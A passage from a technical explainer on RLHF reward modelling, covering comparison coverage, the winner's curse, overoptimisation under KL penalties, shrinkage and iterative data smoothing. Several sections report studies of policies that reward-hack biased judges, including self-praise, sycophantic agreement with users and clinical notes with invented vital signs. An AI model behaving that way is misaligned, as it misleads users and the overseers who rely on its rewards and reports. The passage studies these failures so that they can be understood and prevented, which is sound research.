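Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities of giving response y to prompt x, β is a scale factor, and c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt.

The offsets matter when developers compare rewards across prompts. For example, if they keep only responses with a reward above 1.5 as training data, they may keep nearly everything for one prompt and nothing for another, regardless of quality. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would determine the offsets.

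### Convergence with one comparison per response

A neural reward model can represent curved relationships between features and reward, so the linear formulas are only a guide. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a convergence theorem for a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, that takes a fixed embedding with d features as its input. Leaving out constants, the error in the predicted win probabilities is at most

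L · log²(n) · n^(−s/(s + d)), with s = (1 + α)β,

where n is the number of comparisons and L the depth of the network. β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α describes how regular the win probabilities are. The error is a KL divergence between true and predicted probabilities, with a cap so that a single confident mistake cannot make it infinite. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the best fit the network can achieve.

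The number of comparisons per response does not appear in the bound. A dataset with one comparison per response can therefore be enough, because the network estimates a single function of the features instead of a separate score for each response.

The bound is much weaker when d is large. Suppose β = 2 and α = 1, so that s = 4. Halving the factor n^(−s/(s + d)) then takes about 11 times as many comparisons with 10 features, but 2^1025 times as many (a number with more than 300 digits) with 4,096 features. Reward models evidently do learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so the true reward must depend on far fewer directions than the embedding has, or be much simpler than the theorem assumes.

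The error is also an average over comparisons like those in the training data. In the length-and-citation example, only 1% of the comparisons are between responses that differ in citations, so even a useless citation weight would barely raise the error.

A small error in the win probability p can still mean a large error in the margin, the difference between two responses' rewards. Sun and colleagues bound the margin's error using the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which rises from 4 for an even match to about 150 when one response's reward is 5 higher. They conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards.

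### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues also ask whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry model. Choosing the best of several responses requires only their order, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order works equally well. They propose a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict from each response alone whether it won or lost its comparison and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

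One study compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets, and existing reward models in place of human annotators. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt. The classifiers generally picked better responses and were less affected by wrong labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

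This test suits the argument because picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Stretching only the highest rewards preserves the order but makes the policy favour those responses more strongly. A classifier can therefore select responses well without giving rewards on the right scale for training.

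Using only the order of the scores doesn't solve the problem of rare features either. When the citation weight has the wrong sign, as it did 21% of the time, the order is wrong too.

### The connectivity degree

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a set of training comparisons covers the comparisons on which developers will test or use the model. Let f and g be any two reward functions that the model can represent, and let Δf be the margin that f gives to a pair of responses. In its general form, the connectivity degree is

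λ_conn = the smallest possible value of [average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs] / [average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs].

The ratio is close to zero if two reward functions can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the test pairs. The training data then cannot show which of the two is right. If the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, the ratio is 1.

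For a linear reward model, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2), where Σ_train and Σ_test are the averages of zzᵀ over the training and test pairs, and z is the difference between the two responses' features. These matrices resemble the Fisher information but leave out the factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that one response is preferred, so the connectivity degree does not depend on the current rewards. When every response to a single prompt has its own score and the test pairs cover all responses evenly, the connectivity degree is proportional to the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph.

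In the length-and-citation example, suppose half the test pairs differ by one unit of length and half by one unit of citation use. The ratio is 1.98 for length and 0.02 for citations, so the connectivity degree is 0.02. If the test pairs had the same mix as the training data, the degree would be 1. A held-out test set from the same source hardly reveals the problem, because only 1% of its pairs vary citations and getting half of those wrong lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

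### Margins and accuracy

A fitted reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − D · C(n) / (k² · λ_conn).

D is a constant, and C(n) grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with the number of comparisons. The subtracted term is an upper bound on the share of pairs whose margin is off by k or more.

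Suppose that 80% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 1 and that D · C(n)/λ_conn is 0.04. With k = 1, the accuracy is then at least 76%. If the connectivity degree were ten times smaller, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 40%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The constants also grow quickly with the range of rewards the model allows, because they include the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest possible margin. This factor is about 9.5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, but about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter, but it cannot predict the accuracy of a real reward model.

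The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues show that this holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two separate distributions and are independent of each other. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log [probability of y among winners / probability of y among losers].

If a kind of response appears only among the winners, the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers is infinite. Experts wrote most of the winners in the expert-written dataset, so a reward model can score well partly by recognising who wrote a response. The winner and loser are not independent when developers create the winner by editing the loser.

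### Tests on synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on 16 random vectors that served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network defined the true rewards, which lay between −1 and 1, and a second network of the same design learned from simulated comparisons.

To test the effect of margins, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that no two responses to a prompt had rewards less than 0.125 apart. The network then ranked more pairs correctly, especially when it had few comparisons. The gain was largest on the pairs whose original rewards were closest.

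An experiment on connectivity kept the true rewards fixed and varied which responses were compared. It drew each losing response with probability proportional to exp(a · r), where r is the response's true reward, and adjusted the winners to match.

| Sampling setting (a) | Responses in most comparisons | Estimated connectivity degree |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | The worst few | 0.03 |
| −4 | Mostly bad ones | 0.96 |
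| 0 | All, fairly evenly | 3.28 |
| 4 | Mostly good ones | 0.49 |
| 16 | The best few | 0.006 |

These values can exceed 1 because the experiments use an earlier definition of the connectivity degree, which has a different scale. The estimates at the two extremes, −16 and 16, are rough (their standard deviations are 96% and 44% of their values), but they are still far below the others.

Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity being a worst-case measure. When it is low, some reward functions are hard to learn, but the true one may not be among them. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, which is the opposite of what they found. Their accuracy bound explains the result better, because a model with high connectivity can still misrank pairs if the margins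 are small or there are too few comparisons.

The next experiment supports this reading. The true rewards were multiplied by different factors, and the losing responses were chosen to make connectivity as high as possible. Higher connectivity improved accuracy when the rewards were far apart, but when they were close together, no increase in connectivity made up for the small margins.

The last test used preferences with cycles, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the preferences followed the model. In both cases, the fitted rewards approached the best available Bradley–Terry approximation, so the extra error came from the cycles and not from a shortage of data.

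### Four preference datasets

To see whether connectivity matters in real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from one dataset for each model. They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a stronger reward model.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
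|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins, but its model is more accurate than those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have much lower connectivity to the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback gives the best accuracy despite lower connectivity than SHP, and they attribute this to its larger margins.

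Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences between them, such as how people or models produced the labels. PKU-SafeRLHF also has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy is no worse.

The connectivity values are more useful for comparing datasets than for judging one dataset alone. In theory, UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test pairs should be about 1, but the reported value is 0.0009. Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, some direction is likely to vary very little in the training sample by chance, and the smallest eigenvalue measures the variance in that direction.

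The margins in the table come from the fitted reward models, but the theorem is about the true margins. An average margin of 10.8, read as log-odds, means a win probability of about 99.998%, yet the model trained on HH-RLHF ranks only 74% of the test pairs correctly. The fitted margins are clearly too large, as expected for a model with thousands of weights and only a few comparisons per weight.

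If a more flexible reward model can represent every linear reward function on the same features, it cannot have higher connectivity than the linear model. Its additional functions create more pairs that might agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Developers can therefore use the linear model's connectivity, which is easy to compute, as an upper limit.

The connectivity degree also depends on the choice of test pairs, and during training the relevant responses are those that the policy writes. Suppose the policy in the length-and-citation example starts to add citations, until half the relevant pairs differ by three units of citation use instead of one. The connectivity degree then falls from 0.02 to about 0.002, although the comparisons and the reward model have not changed.

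## How choosing the highest score picks out overrated responses

An estimate based on few comparisons is about as likely to be too low as too high. But when developers pick the response with the highest estimate, they usually pick one whose estimate is too high.

Suppose a prompt has 100 responses, all with a true reward of 0. The reward estimates for 90 of them have a standard error of 0.2. The other ten have a standard error of 2, because annotators rarely compared responses like them. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The highest of the 90 precise estimates averages about 0.5, and the highest of the ten imprecise ones about 3.1. The top estimate belongs to one of the ten about 99 times in 100, so it also averages about 3.1. The lowest estimate averages about −3.1, but nobody chooses that response, so its error doesn't offset the overestimate.

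This hardly changes if one of the 90 responses is better. With a true reward of 1, that response comes first only about 3% of the time.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. More candidates also make the problem worse for rewards. With 100 imprecise estimates instead of ten, the highest would average about 5.0.

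When true rewards differ, the highest estimate contains some real quality as well as error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the case where all candidates have the same standard error s. If the true rewards have variance V, the highest of K estimates is too high by an average of

κ · s² / √(V + s²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, or 1.54 for ten candidates. With an average true reward of 0 and V = 1, the results for ten candidates are:

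| Standard error | Highest estimate | True reward of that response | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

A policy doesn't simply pick the top response, because the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. Most papers write β for the strength of this penalty, which appeared earlier as τ. The policy with the best trade-off between estimated reward and KL divergence gives each response the probability

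π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the reference model, r̂ the estimated reward and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

An error of +3 multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by exp(3) ≈ 20 when β is 1 and by exp(6) ≈ 403 when β is 0.5. A response that starts at 0.1% therefore rises to about 2% when β is 1 and 29% when β is 0.5. An error of −3 can lower its probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

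If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, they multiply a response's probability by exp(s²/(2β²)) on average. Suppose 10% of the reference model's responses are of a rare kind with a true reward of −1 and a standard error of 2, while the rest have a true reward of 0 and a standard error of 0.2. With very many responses and independent errors, the optimal policy is as follows.

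| Penalty strength β | Share of the rare kind | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 9% | −0.09 |
| 1 | 23% | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 98% | −0.98 |

Although the reward estimates are unbiased throughout, the policy improves slightly under a strong penalty and writes almost only the worse responses under a weak one.

A real reward model's errors on different responses are correlated because it scores them all with the same weights. In the length-and-citation example, the citation weight had a standard error of 0.63. If citation use in the reference model's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy shifts its average by θ̂/β, where θ̂ is the estimated weight. A weight that is too high leads to too many citations, and a negative weight reduces them. On average, the estimated gain exceeds the true gain by s²/β, where s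 is the weight's standard error. With a true weight of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the estimated gain averages 1.3, while the true gain averages 0.5. For length, the overestimate is only 0.008.

### When the penalty protects against rare errors

A response with starting probability p takes a large share of the policy's output only if its estimated reward leads the others by about β · log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million response, the required lead is 13.8 when β is 1 and 2.8 when β is 0.2.

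A judge can look accurate and still make errors large enough to matter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive reward. If the judge gives them +1 and they make up 1% of outputs, its mean squared error is only 0.04. Once β drops to 0.22, bad outputs make up half of the optimal policy's outputs.

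Whether a KL penalty can work at all depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the estimated rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average estimated reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as desired.

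Their construction makes extreme responses slightly more common. Suppose a response has probability 1/t³ of getting a reward above t. Raising that probability to 1/t adds at least about 1 to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08 for t = 100 and 0.002 for t = 10,000. If errors cause the extreme rewards, the true reward hardly changes, because 99.99% of the policy's responses in the second case are the same as before.

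The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Errors still account for part of the KL divergence in this case, but they don't reverse the gain in true reward.

The open reward models tested look light-tailed. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were roughly normal. In a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, using the best one found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when logarithms are natural) and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases. A fit can also produce an extreme reward without heavy-tailed noise in the labels, as with the option that annotators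 compared once, against a thousand times for its rival.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this keeps the estimated reward finite at any fixed divergence.

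Training can also miss errors that the optimal policy would exploit, because it learns only from responses that the policy writes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments on two datasets with deliberately biased judges. The policies learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets. They did not exploit a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset or towards a certain format on the other, possibly because the favoured behaviour was too rare for training to find.

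### Measurements of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that further training raises the estimated reward while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled the comparisons for smaller reward models, and they treated its reward as the true one.

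They optimised against the smaller models with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using n up to 1,000, and that form then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is too large.

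With a reward model of fixed size, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes through the same data did not. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

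Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, for which estimated and true reward are less closely linked. They do so because simple noise cannot explain the fall. If the estimated reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal size for every response, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true reward.

Unequal noise can make the expected true reward fall, at least in best-of-n sampling. Suppose true rewards have variance 1, and 90% of estimates have a standard error of 0.2 and 10% a standard error of 2. The expected true reward is 0.9 for an estimate of 1, 1.6 for an estimate of 2, and only 0.9 for an estimate of 4, because nearly all estimates that high are imprecise. Under the optimal KL-penalised policy, errors that are independent of the true reward do not cause a fall, even if they are unequal.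 The errors have to be related to the true reward, as Kwa and colleagues suspect they were in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Such a relation would arise if rarely compared responses were also worse than average, as in the table above.

### The number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

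σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. The formula also suggests how far a policy should move. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

In one set of experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

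These experiments separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of model size and label noise, but not from the effect of coverage, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, which increased both the number of comparisons and their range.

### Which responses receive labels

Dandapanthula and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of coverage. They keep the number of labels fixed and change only which outputs receive them, although each label is a rating of a single output rather than a comparison of two.

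In one experiment, a language model answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. The model agrees with the user 3.1% of the time, but the judge that scores its answers rewards agreement. Optimising against this judge with β = 0.25 raises the error rate to 37.7%. The judge's reward is then replaced with the correct one for each labelled answer. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate is still above 33%, because 97% of the labels go to correct answers. When half the labels go to wrong answers, the error rate falls to 2.1%. The optimal policy has an exact formula here, so neither the training algorithm nor model size can explain the difference.

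A second experiment uses clinical notes. The judge rewards complete notes and so overrates those with invented vital signs. A language model revises the judge's instructions after seeing eight notes labelled by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of physicians. The policy then trains against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rises from 1.6% to 19.8% if the eight are ordinary notes, but falls to 1.0% if the sampling favours rarer ones.

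Other evidence is consistent with poor coverage as a cause of overoptimisation but does not rule out other causes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that overoptimisation shrinks when developers repeatedly collect comparisons on the current policy's responses, with improvements levelling off after three rounds. Each round adds data as well as coverage, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, on 15 datasets, responses that exploit the reward model lie far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation, but a policy that exploited a biased judge might also produce such distant responses.

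*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tests whether the direction of errors matters when a model trains on its own reward judgements. Rewards that were too high did much more harm than rewards that were too low when the total error was the same. Correcting every underestimate helped less than correcting only some of the overestimates.

### Biased judges and misspecified models

Some researchers put more weight on systematic bias than on scarce data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why models agree with users' false beliefs more often after RLHF. They work with the annotators' exact preference probabilities, as if the number of comparisons were unlimited. Even then, if annotators favour agreement in a particular way, the learned reward favours it too, and optimisation makes it more common.

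Under their condition for amplification, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r̂/β) is higher among responses that show it than among the rest. When β is small, a few very high rewards can dominate that average, so rare errors in r̂ can make a behaviour more common even if its ordinary average reward is lower.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' working conditions can push many of their judgements in the same direction, and that a larger dataset may not correct this. Experiments with a gold model cannot test the claim, because the gold model's judgements are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

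A reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model larger than the reward model to imitate human preferences that no reward model can fully capture, so the results partly reflect the reward model's limited size. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example outside language models in which a linear model predicts past outcomes very accurately, but the option it ranks highest is worthless. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation can move a policy in the wrong direction even with unlimited comparisons. In its example, the failure disappears if annotators compare one particular pair much more often than the others, so the choice of comparisons can matter even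 without sampling noise.

The formula for the optimal policy allows a rough comparison of bias and noise. A bias of b in favour of one kind of response multiplies its relative probability by exp(b/β), and random errors multiply it by exp(s²/(2β²)) on average. The two effects are equal when b = s²/(2β). If a reward rests on n comparisons with equally good responses, s² is about 4/n. With β = 0.5, a bias of 0.1 then has the same average effect as the noise from 40 comparisons. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises this number to 200. Bias therefore matters more than noise for kinds of response with thousands of comparisons, and less for those with only a few.

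## Shrinking scores that rest on few comparisons

Shrinkage pulls scores towards a common value, most strongly when few comparisons support them. In the simplest case, the only data is a single win, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the winner's lead is infinite. An analyst can add one imaginary draw, which counts as half a win and half a loss. The record is then 1.5 wins to 0.5 losses, and the estimated lead is log 3, or 1.10.

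Another option is to assume, before seeing any results, that the lead follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. Statisticians call this assumption a prior. The most probable lead d, given the prior and the results, then satisfies

wins · (1 − p) − losses · p = d / V,

where p is the fitted chance of winning. The left-hand side is the slope of the log-likelihood, and the right-hand side is the pull of the prior towards zero. For one win and V = 1, the solution is 0.40.

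| Record | Maximum likelihood | One imaginary draw | Normal prior, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 0 losses | Infinite | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 wins, 0 losses | Infinite | 3.04 | 1.63 |
| 100 wins, 0 losses | Infinite | 5.30 | 3.36 |
| 8 wins, 2 losses | 1.39 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| 80 wins, 20 losses | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.31 |

The choice of method makes little difference with 80 wins and 20 losses, but it matters a lot for a record with no losses, even a long one, because without the prior or the imaginary draw, the estimated lead would be infinite.

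Shrinkage also corrects the overestimate that comes from picking the highest score. In the earlier example with ten candidates, true rewards of variance 1 and a standard error of 2, the highest estimate averaged 3.44 and that response's true reward averaged 0.69. Shrinking with a normal prior of the correct variance multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2, which turns 3.44 into 0.69.

### Choosing the prior

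Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, suggests setting the strength of shrinkage by asking how likely a player who has won one game is to win the next. If the answer is q, the analyst adds

δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

imaginary wins in each direction. An answer of 75% gives δ = 0.5, which is the single imaginary draw. An answer of 99% gives about 0.01, and 60% gives 2.

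Glickman adds these results to every pair of players, including pairs that never met, so they also connect a disconnected comparison graph. In a second version, every player has imaginary wins and losses against a "phantom player" whose score is fixed at zero. Both versions act much like a normal prior when leads are small, but their pull levels off for large leads, while a normal prior's keeps growing. One imaginary draw resembles a normal prior with variance 4. That normal prior gives a lead of 1.04 after one win and 4.48 after 100.

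The prior determines the score of a response that nobody has compared. A normal prior centred on zero gives such a response an average score. With variance 1, it puts about 95% of leads at win probabilities between 12% and 88%. If the imaginary draw is treated as a prior, it allows much larger differences, with a 45% chance that one response leads the other by more than 2.

These assumptions also affect how an analyst should summarise the result. Fang and colleagues note that the estimate can be the most probable value, as in the table, or the average over all values that the prior and data allow. After one win, the average is 0.41 with the normal prior but 2.0 with the imaginary draw, because the imaginary draw gives very large leads more probability.

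In reward data, a phantom player would connect responses to different prompts, but only by assuming that each prompt's responses are centred on the same value. No annotator compared responses across prompts, so the resulting differences between prompts would reflect that assumption.

Shrinkage can apply to a reward model's weights instead of to separate scores. In the length-and-citation example, 1,000 comparisons varied length and only ten varied citations. A normal prior with variance 1 on each weight keeps about 99.6% of the estimated length weight and 71% of the estimated citation weight. If the true citation weight is 0.5, the typical error of its estimate falls from 0.63 to 0.47. The chance that the estimate has the wrong sign remains 21%, because shrinkage reduces the size of an estimate without changing its sign.

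Analysts can also choose the strength of the shrinkage by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. Glickman warns that this can be unstable when data are scarce. The held-out data should also match the intended use. To test predictions for newcomers, he suggests holding out all comparisons of selected players. For reward models, the equivalent would be to hold out whole kinds of response, since a random sample of comparisons would contain few of the rare kinds.

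### Early stopping

Stopping training early shrinks scores without an explicit prior. If all scores start equal, every fitted win probability is one half, so the first gradient step raises the winner of each comparison and lowers the loser by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues show that, after this step, the difference between two options is proportional to

(wins − losses of the first) − (wins − losses of the second).

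In the three-option example, option 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2. If option 3 wins its only comparison with option 1, the three options have net wins of about 461, −462 and 1. Option 1 therefore ranks first after one training step, although full training would put option 3 infinitely far above it.

The same step puts option 3 well above option 2, although the two are equally good. Rarely compared options stay near the starting value, which is higher than the scores of options known to be bad. Net wins also favour options that annotators compared often. An option with 520 wins and 480 losses has 40 net wins, twice as many as an option that won all 20 of its comparisons.

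Longer training corrects much of this before one-sided leads become extreme. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model with more features than examples. The predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow if training stops at the right time, but the expected loss is infinite if training continues to convergence. The weights during training resemble those fitted with a normal prior. When the stopping time and prior strength are suitably matched, their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and their directions by at most 45 degrees. The right stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem does not give a practical stopping rule.

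### How far one epoch solves the problem

Many developers train reward models for only one epoch (a single pass through the data). *RLBFF* (2025) says Bradley–Terry reward models are known to overfit after that, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also advises training for only one epoch. *Command A* (2025) reports that, during development of Cohere's model of that name, a second epoch caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". One could object that this standard practice already prevents extreme scores.

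Shrinkage prevents infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that underfitting the reward model is crucial to RLHF because finite rewards let the KL penalty keep the policy near the reference model. Direct preference optimisation, by contrast, has no separate reward model to underfit.

But the amount of training in one epoch varies. *RewardBench 2* reports experiments with reward models trained on the Tülu 3 mixture at three learning rates, which set the size of each step. At the two lower rates, a second epoch raised the average benchmark score from 57.2 to 60.1 and from 60.0 to 63.5. At the highest rate, it lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9. The experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used five epochs. When comparisons overlap, one epoch also uses some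 responses more than once. If annotators rank nine responses to a prompt, one pass through all the pairs uses each response eight times.

A second difficulty is that no single stopping time suits every feature. Suppose plain gradient descent uses each comparison once, with a step size that lets the model learn 99% of a weight from 1,000 comparisons. For small margins, the model learns approximately the following share of the estimated weight.

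| Comparisons that vary the feature | Normal prior, variance 1 | One epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 5% |
| 100 | 96% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99% |

One epoch of training barely changes the weight of a feature with ten comparisons, which limits the damage from a wrong estimate. It also uses little of the information in 100 comparisons, which would be enough to estimate a weight with a standard error of 0.2. A larger step size would use more of that information, but it would also let margins on the common feature grow further if its results were one-sided. With Adam, the weights of rare features can change faster than these figures suggest.

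Experiments by Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that early stopping is not enough. They chose the ordinary reward model with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, so its training had stopped before overfitting became visible. Policies trained against it still overoptimised within a few thousand steps.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels as well as the reward model. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 if its first option won and 0 if it lost. Every epoch then has two steps:

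1. The reward model takes a gradient step, of size α, towards the current labels.
2. Each label moves towards the updated model's predicted win probability p, according to new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · p.

Suppose γ = 0.7 and the model gives a recorded winner a 55% chance of winning after the first epoch. The winner's label falls from 1 to 0.685, so the next epoch pushes less strongly toward a large gap between the two scores. If the model had given the winner a 90% chance, the label would be 0.93. Labels therefore stay closer to the recorded result when the model has already learned to predict it.

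Two step sizes, α for the rewards and γ for the labels, determine which scores shrink. When each option has its own reward and a pair accounts for m of the n comparisons, the pair's rewards adjust at a speed proportional to α · m/n, while its labels adjust at speed γ. If m is large enough for the rewards to move much faster, the fitted win probability reaches the observed win rate before the labels change much. If m is small, the labels fall to about one half before the rewards have moved, so the gap between the two rewards stays near zero.

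For small steps, the final lead has a simple formula. Let w be the share of the pair's comparisons that the first option won, and y the average of their labels, which starts at w. In each step,

change in lead d = α · (m/n) · (y − p)

change in y = γ · (p − y).

The lead rises in proportion to the fall in the average label, and both stop when y equals p. This gives

d = [α / (nγ)] · m · (w − p).

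Since m · (w − p) equals wins · (1 − p) − losses · p, this is the equation for a normal prior with variance α/(nγ). With a variance of 1, one win gives a lead of 0.40 and 100 straight wins give 3.36, as in the first table. Iterative data smoothing is therefore another way to apply a normal prior in this simple setting. The equivalence also holds for linear reward models that start with all weights at zero, but not necessarily for full neural networks.

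Zhu and colleagues instead prove that all rewards eventually become equal, so the method works only if training stops in time. Their proof uses one shared label for all comparisons of a pair, which moves the labels of recorded wins and losses in opposite directions. In the algorithm itself, each comparison has its own label. All labels for a pair then move towards the same probability, and the leads settle at the values above.

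They also tried weighting each comparison by the model's confidence in its recorded result. In theory, this version can end at the true rewards, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and performed worse than changing the labels.

### Tests of iterative data smoothing

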